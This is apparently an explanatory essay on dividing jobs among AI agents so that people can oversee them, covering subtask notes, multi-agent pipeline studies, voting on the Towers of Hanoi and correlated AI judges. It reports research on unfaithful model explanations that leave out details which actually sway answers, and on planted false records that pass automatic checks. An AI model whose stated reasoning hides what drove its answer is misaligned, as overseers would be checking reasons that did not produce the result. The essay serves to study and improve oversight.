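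The models understood what to do and mentioned the irrelevant text only briefly, if at all. But they reasoned for less time, mainly because they did less checking once they had a first answer. To test this, the researchers removed the last few words from one model's nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens (short pieces of text) 21 per cent of the time with no extra text in front of the problem, and 46 per cent of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

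Shorter reasoning didn't always mean worse answers. Reasoning shrank most, by 74 per cent, on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Gemini 3 Flash lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In a follow-up on the mathematics problems, most of the damage was on the medium and hard ones, where an overseer most needs the model to check its work. All the added material was irrelevant by design, so these results don't show that relevant context is harmful.

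The case that isolation makes reasoning more faithful looks weaker than it did in 2023. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tried their own version of the separate-contexts method on three newer models. Each question described two people who differed in a trait such as age or disability, then asked something the description didn't settle. The main score was the correlation between how much each detail changed the model's answer and how often its explanation mentioned that detail. The method raised this score from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78, and from 0.62 to 0.72. These gains are small, and the margins of error overlap widely. On a second measure, the method helped two models slightly and made the third worse.

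For one model, Luo and colleagues also counted the details that strongly affected answers but seldom appeared in explanations. Splitting questions into subquestions did not reduce their number. The model sees the whole question when it decides what to ask, so a bias can shape the subquestions before any isolated worker sees them. The deception questions had a similar problem, since the fault was in the list of subtasks rather than in the answers.

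Their alternative is to delete the context that the model's explanation gives no weight to. After the model answers and explains its answer, a second model finds these details, and the first model answers again without them. If a model recommends a nurse without mentioning gender, it has to choose again with everyone's gender removed. This cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for the model in that count. For the two Qwen models they tested, combining deletion with separate contexts gave the best scores on both measures.

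Deletion has its own risks. One model gave different reasons each time it was asked, so the method deleted different details on each run and did not reduce the hidden influences overall. Removing one detail can also change the meaning of the others. For example, if the model left "college graduate" out of its explanation of the film review, the method would delete that phrase and remove one of the clues to the activists' age.

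A designer can't use accuracy to judge whether the stated reasoning is faithful. *RFEval* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.09 between the two across models and tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A workflow can produce good answers for reasons that don't appear in its output, and an overseer who reads the stated reasons would then be checking reasons that didn't produce the answer.

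### What to pass along with a subtask

In most of these cases, the people who did badly with little context lacked a few particular facts, not the whole background. A note of five or six lines can carry a lot of what they needed. For the film review, a subtask might look like this:

- **Question:** Are the activists in this film still at high school?
- **Purpose:** To decide whether the film "features a group of high-school activists".
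- **Meaning:** "High-school" refers to their schooling at the time of the story, not to how they behave.
- **Evidence:** The two quotations, marked in the full review.
- **Also look for:** Ages, jobs, and any mention of college.
- **Answer:** Yes, no, or "the review does not settle this", with the sentences relied on.

The note includes the purpose so the worker can tell which details matter, as with the book summaries. It should state the purpose as the question the work will help answer, not the answer someone hopes for. The note therefore leaves out who proposed the claim and what earlier judges thought of it. An overseer who also wants to know whether the worker can be swayed should test that separately.

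Linking to the full source takes little effort and lets the worker check whether a quotation means what it seems to. A worker can read a whole film review in a few minutes, but nobody can read all of a thousand pages of logs, so there the worker needs a search tool and some guidance on what to search for. The line on what else to look for helps with missing evidence, because a worker who has been asked about ages will more easily notice that a review never mentions anyone's age. Writing that line is also useful in itself, because the writer has to think about what would prove the claim false.

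Work that continues over several turns also needs a record. Relay suggests keeping it short, with the next step at the top and failed attempts below, where a newcomer can skip them. The record should also include at least one case with a known answer, like 9876543210, so that each new worker can test the inherited work before adding to it. AI agents that hand over work in a pipeline need the same kind of record, though they can read a long one faster than a person.

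A worker's answer matters as much as the context they receive. If a worker answers only "60 per cent" for the high-school claim, the next person can't see the reason for the doubt. From the seven-word answer "Probably, but 'kids' could be an insult", the next person knows what to check.

Before relying on a note like this, a designer can test it on old cases with known answers. One group of workers gets only the question, and another gets the question and the note. In half of each group's cases, the designer adds a wrong suggestion from a supposed colleague. If the note raises accuracy only in the cases without a wrong suggestion, it probably contains something the workers would do better without.

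## Splitting a job among several AI agents

In an agent pipeline, a model writes the note that goes with each subtask. It writes new notes for every job, so nobody can test them on old cases first. The worker has only the information in its note, so omissions can greatly affect its work.

### One job, from request to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system with a common design that lets Claude models research a question on the web. A lead agent, the orchestrator, makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates several workers and gives each a research task. The workers search at the same time, each in a separate context, and send back their findings. The orchestrator combines these and either sends out more workers or writes the report. Finally, another agent goes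 through the report and the documents to add citations.

Here is an invented job for such a pipeline, with the losses at each step:

1. A councillor asks what trams have cost per kilometre in similar cities. The route crosses an old bridge, which the councillor mentioned earlier in the conversation. Everyone at the town hall knows the bridge is weak, so the councillor doesn't say so, and the orchestrator never learns it.
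2. The orchestrator splits the question by country and sends each of three workers one line, such as "Find the cost per kilometre of recent tram lines in France". It leaves out the bridge altogether, so no worker looks for lines that needed one rebuilt.
3. The worker on France opens thirty pages, relies on four, and returns "38 million". It doesn't mention that two of the four disagreed, or that the figure excludes vehicles.
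4. The worker on Britain returns 61 million, with vehicles included. The worker on Germany returns 44 million, in the prices of ten years ago. Neither message mentions these choices.
5. The orchestrator averages the three figures and reports "about 48 million". The reader no longer sees how far apart they were, which was the one remaining sign of trouble.
6. The citation agent finds a page that supports each figure, and every citation is correct.

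Some of this loss is deliberate, because the orchestrator's context window would soon fill up if every worker returned all the pages it had opened. The mismatch between the three figures is a different problem, because no worker noticed that it was making a choice. Asking all three workers for "today's prices, vehicles included" would have prevented it, but the orchestrator would have had to anticipate that they might differ on these points.

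### Cognition's objection

The best-known argument against multi-agent designs is about choices that nobody notices. It comes from Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in June 2025, a day before Anthropic's account appeared. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* quotes the post's conclusion that in 2025 collaborating agents produced only "fragile systems".

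Yan gives the example of agents building a copy of the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. Both might do what the orchestrator asked and still produce a background that looks like a Mario game and a bird from a different game. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) gives the two principles that Yan drew from such cases. Agents should share the full record of their work instead of single messages, and designers should remember that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict.

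Agents that work at the same time can make conflicting decisions even when they share the full record, Yan explained in the jxnl.co interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Each can see everything that happened before they started, but not what the others are deciding now. He preferred to run agents one after another, so that the second knows everything the first did. On long jobs that record outgrows the model's context, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. Yan accepted helpers that only read, for example to find which files use a certain function, because they make few decisions that could conflict. Even these can return contradictory findings to a main agent that lacks the context to resolve them.

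Anthropic's results were much more favourable. On its internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

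But this was a reading job whose parts hardly affect each other, since knowing who is on one company's board doesn't help a worker find out who is on another's. Anthropic itself called most coding a poor fit for splitting among agents, along with other work that has many dependencies or needs every agent to share the same context, so the two companies disagreed less than their titles suggested.

They have moved closer since. Yan's follow-up of April 2026 reports that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which, as Cognition summarises it, "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In other words, many agents may read, advise and criticise, but only one at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three such arrangements:

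- A reviewing agent examines the code that Devin has written. It finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, and about 58 per cent of them are severe.
- A small, fast model does the work and can consult a larger one. This disappointed at first, because the small model was bad at knowing when to ask for help and what to ask. It worked better when both models were strong.
- A manager agent splits a large job, such as a week of changes across several services, among other copies of Devin and combines their results.

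The reviewer is a partial exception to Yan's first principle, because Cognition withholds the coder's history from it. The reviewer starts with only the changes, without hours of accumulated text, and has to work out for itself what the code does. The coder then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which objections to act on. A count of bugs caught doesn't show how many got through, or whether a reviewer that had seen the history would have caught more. Cognition also hasn't solved the problem of what to do when one worker discovers something the others need to know.

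Anthropic's advice is also fairly restrictive. According to gu-log, an undated guide from the company lists three situations that justify using several agents: when irrelevant material is crowding the context, when the work can be done in parallel, and when the parts need different specialists.

### What a message can carry

Anthropic's gain of 90 per cent came with much heavier use of tokens. Its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A single agent given as many tokens might have done as well.

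Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that in principle it should. They use the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that a message cannot carry more about its source than the sender had. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent would have in front of it, and M the messages that a pipeline produces from C. Then

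I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could always write M itself and then do whatever the pipeline's last agent would have done with it. It would be wrong exactly as often, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the pipeline's.

Suppose one of eight accounts made a forbidden payment, and each is equally likely to have done so. The full record shows which account it was. If a summary only narrows it down to two, even a very capable reader who sees only the summary has a 50% chance of picking the wrong one.

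But the inequality describes what a perfect reader could extract, and models read long texts imperfectly. Suppose an agent with the whole record misses the decisive line 70 per cent of the time and, when it does, guesses among the eight accounts. It will be right about 39 per cent of the time. If workers who each read a short stretch can reliably produce the summary, the agent that gets only that summary will be right 50 per cent of the time. Tran and Kiela predict that splitting the job will become competitive as a single agent gets worse at using its context.

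The inequality also compares a pipeline with a single agent that has the same material. In Anthropic's system, workers open pages that the orchestrator never reads and send it new information. A single agent that fills its context window before reaching those pages has a smaller C, so the theorem doesn't show that it would do better than the pipeline.

### One agent and many on the same budget

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require chaining several facts together. They gave a single agent and a team of agents the same limit on thinking tokens, so the team's members had to share it. Thinking tokens are the text a model produces while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. In the main comparison, the team's planner listed steps, workers did them in order and passed messages forward, and another agent wrote the answer. The table shows accuracy averaged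 over four models and two sets of questions.

| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Specialist roles | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Several attempts, with a judge choosing one | 28.0% | 31.0% |

Most of the teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set that result aside because no design can reason usefully in so little text. At every larger budget, they found the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. It also used fewer tokens than any of the teams.

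The averages at 500 tokens mask some differences between models. With the two open models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, the single agent beat the sequential team by two to five percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential team won on one set of questions, by 66 per cent to 60. However, a single call to Gemini tends to stop reasoning well short of its token limit, so a team that makes several calls gets more reasoning out of the same limit. Anyone comparing designs therefore has to measure the tokens used as well as set a limit.

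These results weaken the claim that dividing work among agents improves their reasoning. They are a weaker objection to dividing work so that the reasoning can be supervised, because the sequential team writes out intermediate results that someone can inspect. Being able to inspect them might be worth a loss of two to five points, provided the final answer actually depends on those intermediate results.

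A team of agents can look much better when nobody equalises the budgets. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organises agents like a company, with a planning office of the kind Taylor wanted. Three executive agents plan the work and assign skills. Below them, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer, sometimes with a specialist's help, and two compliance officers finalise it and check its format.

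The hierarchy beat a flat team of the same agents in seven of nine comparisons, and used 46 to 79 per cent fewer tokens in all nine. It also beat a single agent every time, but used far more tokens. On one reading test, GPT-5 mini scored 31 out of 100 alone, using 458 tokens per question, and 63 in the hierarchy, using 3,245. Part of the gain may come from an agent in the hierarchy whose job was to fit the answer to the test's requirements. The comparison is decent evidence that organising a team reduces wasted effort, but much weaker evidence for using a team instead of a single agent.

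### Parallel work and sequential work

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks that require an agent to act, see what happens and adjust. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
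- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three workers and reviews what they send back, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with one another for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also talk to each other.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the work instead.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
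|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis had the clearest gains, with success rising from 35 to 63 per cent under an orchestrator. One worker could look at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, without waiting for the others. In *Minecraft*, where each action changes what the agent can do next, all four kinds of team did much worse than the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory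 that everyone could already see, so only the third had necessary work.

Across all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average. This average doesn't help in choosing a design, because individual results ranged from an 81 per cent gain to a 70 per cent loss.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, by iterations in one place and by tokens in another, but their other figures don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while three workers under an orchestrator could take 45 in total. The teams also took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as single agents. If the teams did have larger budgets, their losses are more striking, but the extra work may explain some of their gain in financial analysis.

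The gap between financial analysis and *Minecraft* supports Simon's point about weak links, but it would be hard to predict from the study's own measure of task complexity, on which financial analysis scores 0.407 and *Minecraft* 0.419. Kim and colleagues also based these scores partly on how badly teams did, so a designer can't calculate one before running a team. The designer would probably get better guidance from tracing which parts of the job need results from other parts.

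One of their findings goes against Taylor's idea of putting the ablest people in the planning office. When the researchers combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company on the web search tasks, the team did better with the weaker model as orchestrator and the stronger one as the workers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7, for example, the team succeeded on 42 per cent of tasks in that arrangement and 37 per cent with the roles reversed. OpenAI's and Google's models showed the same pattern, though the differences were only two to five points on a set of 100 tasks.

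### Two measures of how errors grow

People often cite this study for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names, and the 17.2 figure doesn't mean that a team of independent agents gives seventeen times as many wrong answers.

The task-level measure is a ratio of failure rates. If P is the share of tasks that a system completes successfully, its error rate is E = 1 − P, and

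task-level amplification = E(team) / E(single agent)

A value above 1 means that the team fails more often than a single agent. Kim and colleagues put this measure at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time, an independent team 37.0 per cent and a centralised team 46.3 per cent. Dividing each team's failure rate by the single agent's gives 1.18 (0.630/0.534) for the independent team and 1.01 (0.537/0.534) for the centralised one.

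The larger figures come from the trace-level measure. Kim and colleagues define it in words, as the extra computation that arises when coordination between agents fails, and estimate it from the tokens in records of the runs. A single agent scores 1.0 by definition, while the debating team scores 7.8 and the hybrid team 5.1. These multiples, like the seventeenfold figure, cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already fail on 53 per cent of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

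The independent team's highest score is also strange, because its agents never coordinate and there are no coordination failures in the researchers' own breakdown of its errors. The trace-level score also didn't help to predict success once the statistical model included the other measures, such as the number of turns. The task-level figure is a better guide to how often a pipeline will be wrong.

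The breakdown of errors is better evidence that an orchestrator helps. Independent teams left out something already established in 24.1 per cent of cases, within the range for single agents, while centralised teams did so in 8.3 per cent. Contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent. So an orchestrator that compares its workers' outputs can restore some of the context that splitting removes. But the orchestrator also created new work, and on average the centralised team succeeded no more often than a single agent. The independent team was an unusually weak design because nothing compared its agents' answers, and even a simple vote might have caught some of the errors.

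### Where the failures begin

A success rate shows how often a pipeline fails but not which part of it to repair. For that, the usual reference is MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers read the cases first and build their categories from what they find. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they analysed more than 200 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

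| Group | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | Unclear instructions or badly defined roles |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Breakdowns in communication and coordination |
| Verification | 21.30% | Missing or inadequate checks of the output |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that a later version of the dataset contains over 1,600 annotated traces, but the shares above come from the earlier, smaller version. The categories are fairly reliable. The annotators' agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

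Nearly four-fifths of the failures were in the instructions or in what passed between agents. This fits the tram job, where every worker did as instructed and the problems came from how the subtasks were worded and what the replies left out. It also supports Wentworth's view that coordinating is difficult even with a shared goal. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these measures alone were not enough. Cemri and colleagues also expected that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organisation.

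Checking still matters despite the small share for verification, because a good check at the end can catch a fault that began in the instructions, and a single run can go wrong in several ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a pipeline that had to estimate a probability. The early stages passed on thin evidence, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the evidence had any substance. Someone could reasonably blame the agents that found so little, the message that omitted how thin the evidence was, or the stage that failed to check it.

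Shares of this kind also can't show which faults are most dangerous. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same faults may be common in discussions that reached the right answer, and an engineer would need to compare the two to know which faults to worry about.

### Whether stronger models change the case

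Better models have weakened the case for splitting jobs that one agent can already hold in its context. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when they allowed for the tendency of results from the same set of tasks to resemble each other. The adjusted analysis still showed that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents do well, which is less surprising.

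The 45 per cent figure also has clear exceptions. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 per cent alone and 79 per cent under an orchestrator. The figure may be a useful reason to try a single agent first, but it isn't enough to rule out using several.

Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models on the web search tasks:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
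| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The model that did best alone gained least from a team, as the 45 per cent rule would suggest. But the "best team" was chosen from four designs after the results were in, and a three-point difference on 100 tasks is only three tasks. The researchers' formula for choosing a design had picked correctly for 87 per cent of the configurations held back from the original data. Here it predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three models, but the hybrid wasn't best for any of them.

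Better models have made it more practical to split jobs that are too large for one agent. Yan argued in 2025 that working with others takes a lot of intelligence, because an engineer has to keep track of what colleagues know and what they still need to be told. Ten months later, his company was running manager agents on week-long jobs. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that designers will stop fixing each worker agent's role in advance, as models learn in training when to create copies of themselves and how to direct them. The model would then do even more of the planning, and an overseer would have no standard division of work to inspect beforehand.

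All of these experiments tested agents on jobs where someone else knew the right answer. An overseer often doesn't know it, so they can't tell whether a single agent is succeeding 30 per cent of the time or 60. As with a subtask note, a designer can first test a single agent and a team on old cases, giving the team the same total number of tokens as the single agent.

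## Checking each step and catching errors

Splitting a job gives an overseer more places to check it. If one agent does a hundred steps and gets the wrong result, someone has to find the fault or start again. A checker can instead test a single step and have only that step redone when each step has its own worker. The best evidence that this works comes from a puzzle with more than a million moves.

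### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In an earlier test, language models that wrote out the whole solution in one go usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed on more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with a system called MAKER. It works like this:

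1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The model sees the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and returns its move and the new position.
2. Separate calls vote on that move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. A program throws out any answer that is too long or badly formatted, and asks again.

The program throws out long answers because a model whose reasoning has become muddled tends to repeat itself. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. The program also throws out badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues had first repaired these automatically, but the repairs hid the muddled reasoning that bad formatting often signaled. Discarding them instead left fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

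### Why voting works so well on single steps

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, after a wrong votes and a + k right ones. Its probability is pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever a is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image like this, so the overall odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. That gives

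chance of getting one step right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The solution is perfect only if all s steps are right. If errors on different steps are independent,

chance of a perfect solution = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle, with a model that is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that the wrong answer wins a step | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of a perfect solution |
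|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so a job 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead k therefore grows in proportion to ln s. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes to settle, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. With k = 4, that is about 4.1 calls per step, or 4.3 million in all.

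Giving each agent many steps is far more expensive than giving it one. The system treats an agent's whole run of moves as one vote, so a single wrong move wastes all the others. If each move is right with probability p, a vote covering m moves is right with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with m. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, the cost is 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per agent as with one, about 150 times with 500, and about 23,000 times with 1,000.

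### What made the puzzle suitable

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle with k = 3 without mistakes. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because larger reasoning models made about as many errors per step and cost more. The error rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, which the formula requires.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle was unusually well suited to the method, though. The prompt supplied the whole strategy: alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each step was a single move, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. Two answers either matched exactly or didn't, so a program could count the votes. Two good risk assessments would rarely match word for word, so someone would have to judge whether they agreed.

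Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to know how reliably models can carry out a plan, and left planning for later. In a first attempt at planning, they had some agents propose ways to split a multiplication and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95 per cent of those with six digits. But multiplication is one of the easiest tasks to split, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that people would disagree on how to split.

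### Steps on which most votes are wrong

Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose that on one step in 100,000 the model gives the right answer only one time in ten and the same wrong answer the other nine times. The 20-disk puzzle would contain about ten such steps, and without voting the model would get about nine of them wrong. With k = 4, the wrong answer would win the vote on each step 6,561 times out of 6,562. Raising k makes the wrong result more certain, so about ten steps would fail whatever k is.

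These steps would be very hard to find in advance because they lower the model's average accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. That was reasonable evidence that bad steps weren't common, but if one step in 100,000 were bad, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90 per cent of the time.

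Step 10,241 of the actual run needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. The wrong answers in the samples that Meyerson and colleagues published all had the same illegal move, but they gave the resulting position in two ways. This split the wrong votes between two candidates and made it easier for the right answer to get three votes ahead. A program that applied the rules of the puzzle would have rejected both wrong positions, but MAKER's filter checked only that each disk appeared exactly once.

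In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that steps like this can make voting fail in a puzzle of fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, the model was given the strategy and made one move per call, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes. The small reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle 76 per cent of the time with 11 checkers of each colour, 16 per cent with 12, and never with 13.

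Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Its usual mistake was to drop a checker while copying a long row of identical ones. That can't happen so easily in the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number. A program that counted the checkers would catch this mistake, but a designer has to know about a mistake before writing a program to catch it.

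Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving each worker slightly more context. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system drops predictions that contradict the moves already made, then counts the remaining predictions as votes on the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success to 100 per cent on puzzles with 11 checkers, 56 per cent with 12 and 76 per cent with 13, using four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. It works because a move can be easier to predict when the model starts from an earlier position. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

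The remedy still depends on disagreement among the votes. On the largest puzzles, the first 16 or 17 votes were often unanimous and wrong, so the system accepted them without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes to 70 on those puzzles to get enough disagreement. An overseer who accepts unanimous votes without further checks would approve these errors.

### A wrong record in the right format

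Tax decisions are closer to ordinary office work. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, had agents decide how value added tax applied to 40 invented transactions, five times each. Each decision had five subtasks: classifying the goods, deciding which country's tax applied, looking up the rate, checking for exemptions and, finally, deciding whether the supplier or the customer had to account for the tax. Santos assigned these subtasks to one, two, three or five workers under an orchestrator, and also tried a single agent without an orchestrator.

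| Design | Correct | Wrong runs that first went wrong at the last subtask | Correct after Santos planted a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 19 of 49 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 33 of 56 | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 19 of 34 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 17 of 34 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 39 of 46 | 31.0% |

With five workers, few errors began in the early subtasks, but the last worker had to reconcile four records that others had written. About twice as many runs first went wrong at that subtask as in the two- and three-worker designs, where the worker who did it also looked up the rate and checked the exemptions. The difference is partly because the smaller designs failed earlier, though splitting the work too finely may also have contributed. In the smaller designs, 15 and 10 runs first went wrong at the rate lookup, compared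 with one run with five workers. A single worker who did every subtask also often failed at the last one.

For the final column, Santos replaced one subtask's record with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. The automatic checks covered format, citations and whether each decision fitted the rule it cited, so the false record usually passed. The designs with an orchestrator replaced the false record in about 78 per cent of cases, but other workers might already have used it by then, and the replacement could be wrong too. Most runs of these designs still passed every check and gave the wrong answer.

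When Santos made a worker time out or a tool fail briefly, accuracy hardly fell in any design. A missing answer is obvious, just as an interruption always was to Simon's watchmakers. *OrchestraBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast. As pipelines grew from three steps to seven, its measure of how far a fault spreads rose from 0.93 to 4.67 for errors of meaning but stayed at zero for tool faults.

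Forty cases are too few to establish the differences in ordinary accuracy, and none remained statistically significant after Santos corrected for multiple tests. The single agent also had an unfair advantage with the false record, because it had already written the rest of its answer when Santos changed the record. Comparing only the designs that have an orchestrator is fairer. The design with one worker lost about 32 percentage points and the others lost 46 to 49, but the margins of error overlap.

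The highest score in the experiment, 88 per cent, was an unintended result of the timeout test. When the single worker under the orchestrator had to restart, it made about two extra attempts at the entire job, and the checks selected among them. This took almost three times as many tokens. Repeating a whole job and checking each attempt can therefore be a serious alternative to checking its parts, at least when the job is small enough to repeat.

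### Checkers that make the same mistakes

An overseer can't usually check a step by matching answers exactly, so AI systems increasingly act as judges. A panel of them is worth fewer opinions than it has members if their errors are correlated. If the errors of each pair of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 2.6.

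Choosing different models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation among ten judges was 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. But no mix of model families or prompts removed the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. If errors continue to overlap more as accuracy improves, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but other judges will share a larger proportion of them.

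Using a variety of models looks more promising in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles, where different models had trouble with largely different moves. Perhaps each model makes its own slips when copying a row of checkers, while errors of judgement come from training data that the models share. Shared errors may also come from the instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models went wrong in the same places when grading against written criteria, possibly because the human graders followed unwritten conventions. If so, writing those conventions down would help more than adding another judge.

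### Second nurses and over-inspectors

Hospitals have long used second checkers, often with discouraging results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 got an independent check. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call priming. Among the doses that required a double-check, those that got one did not have significantly fewer errors, although each check took more than six minutes.

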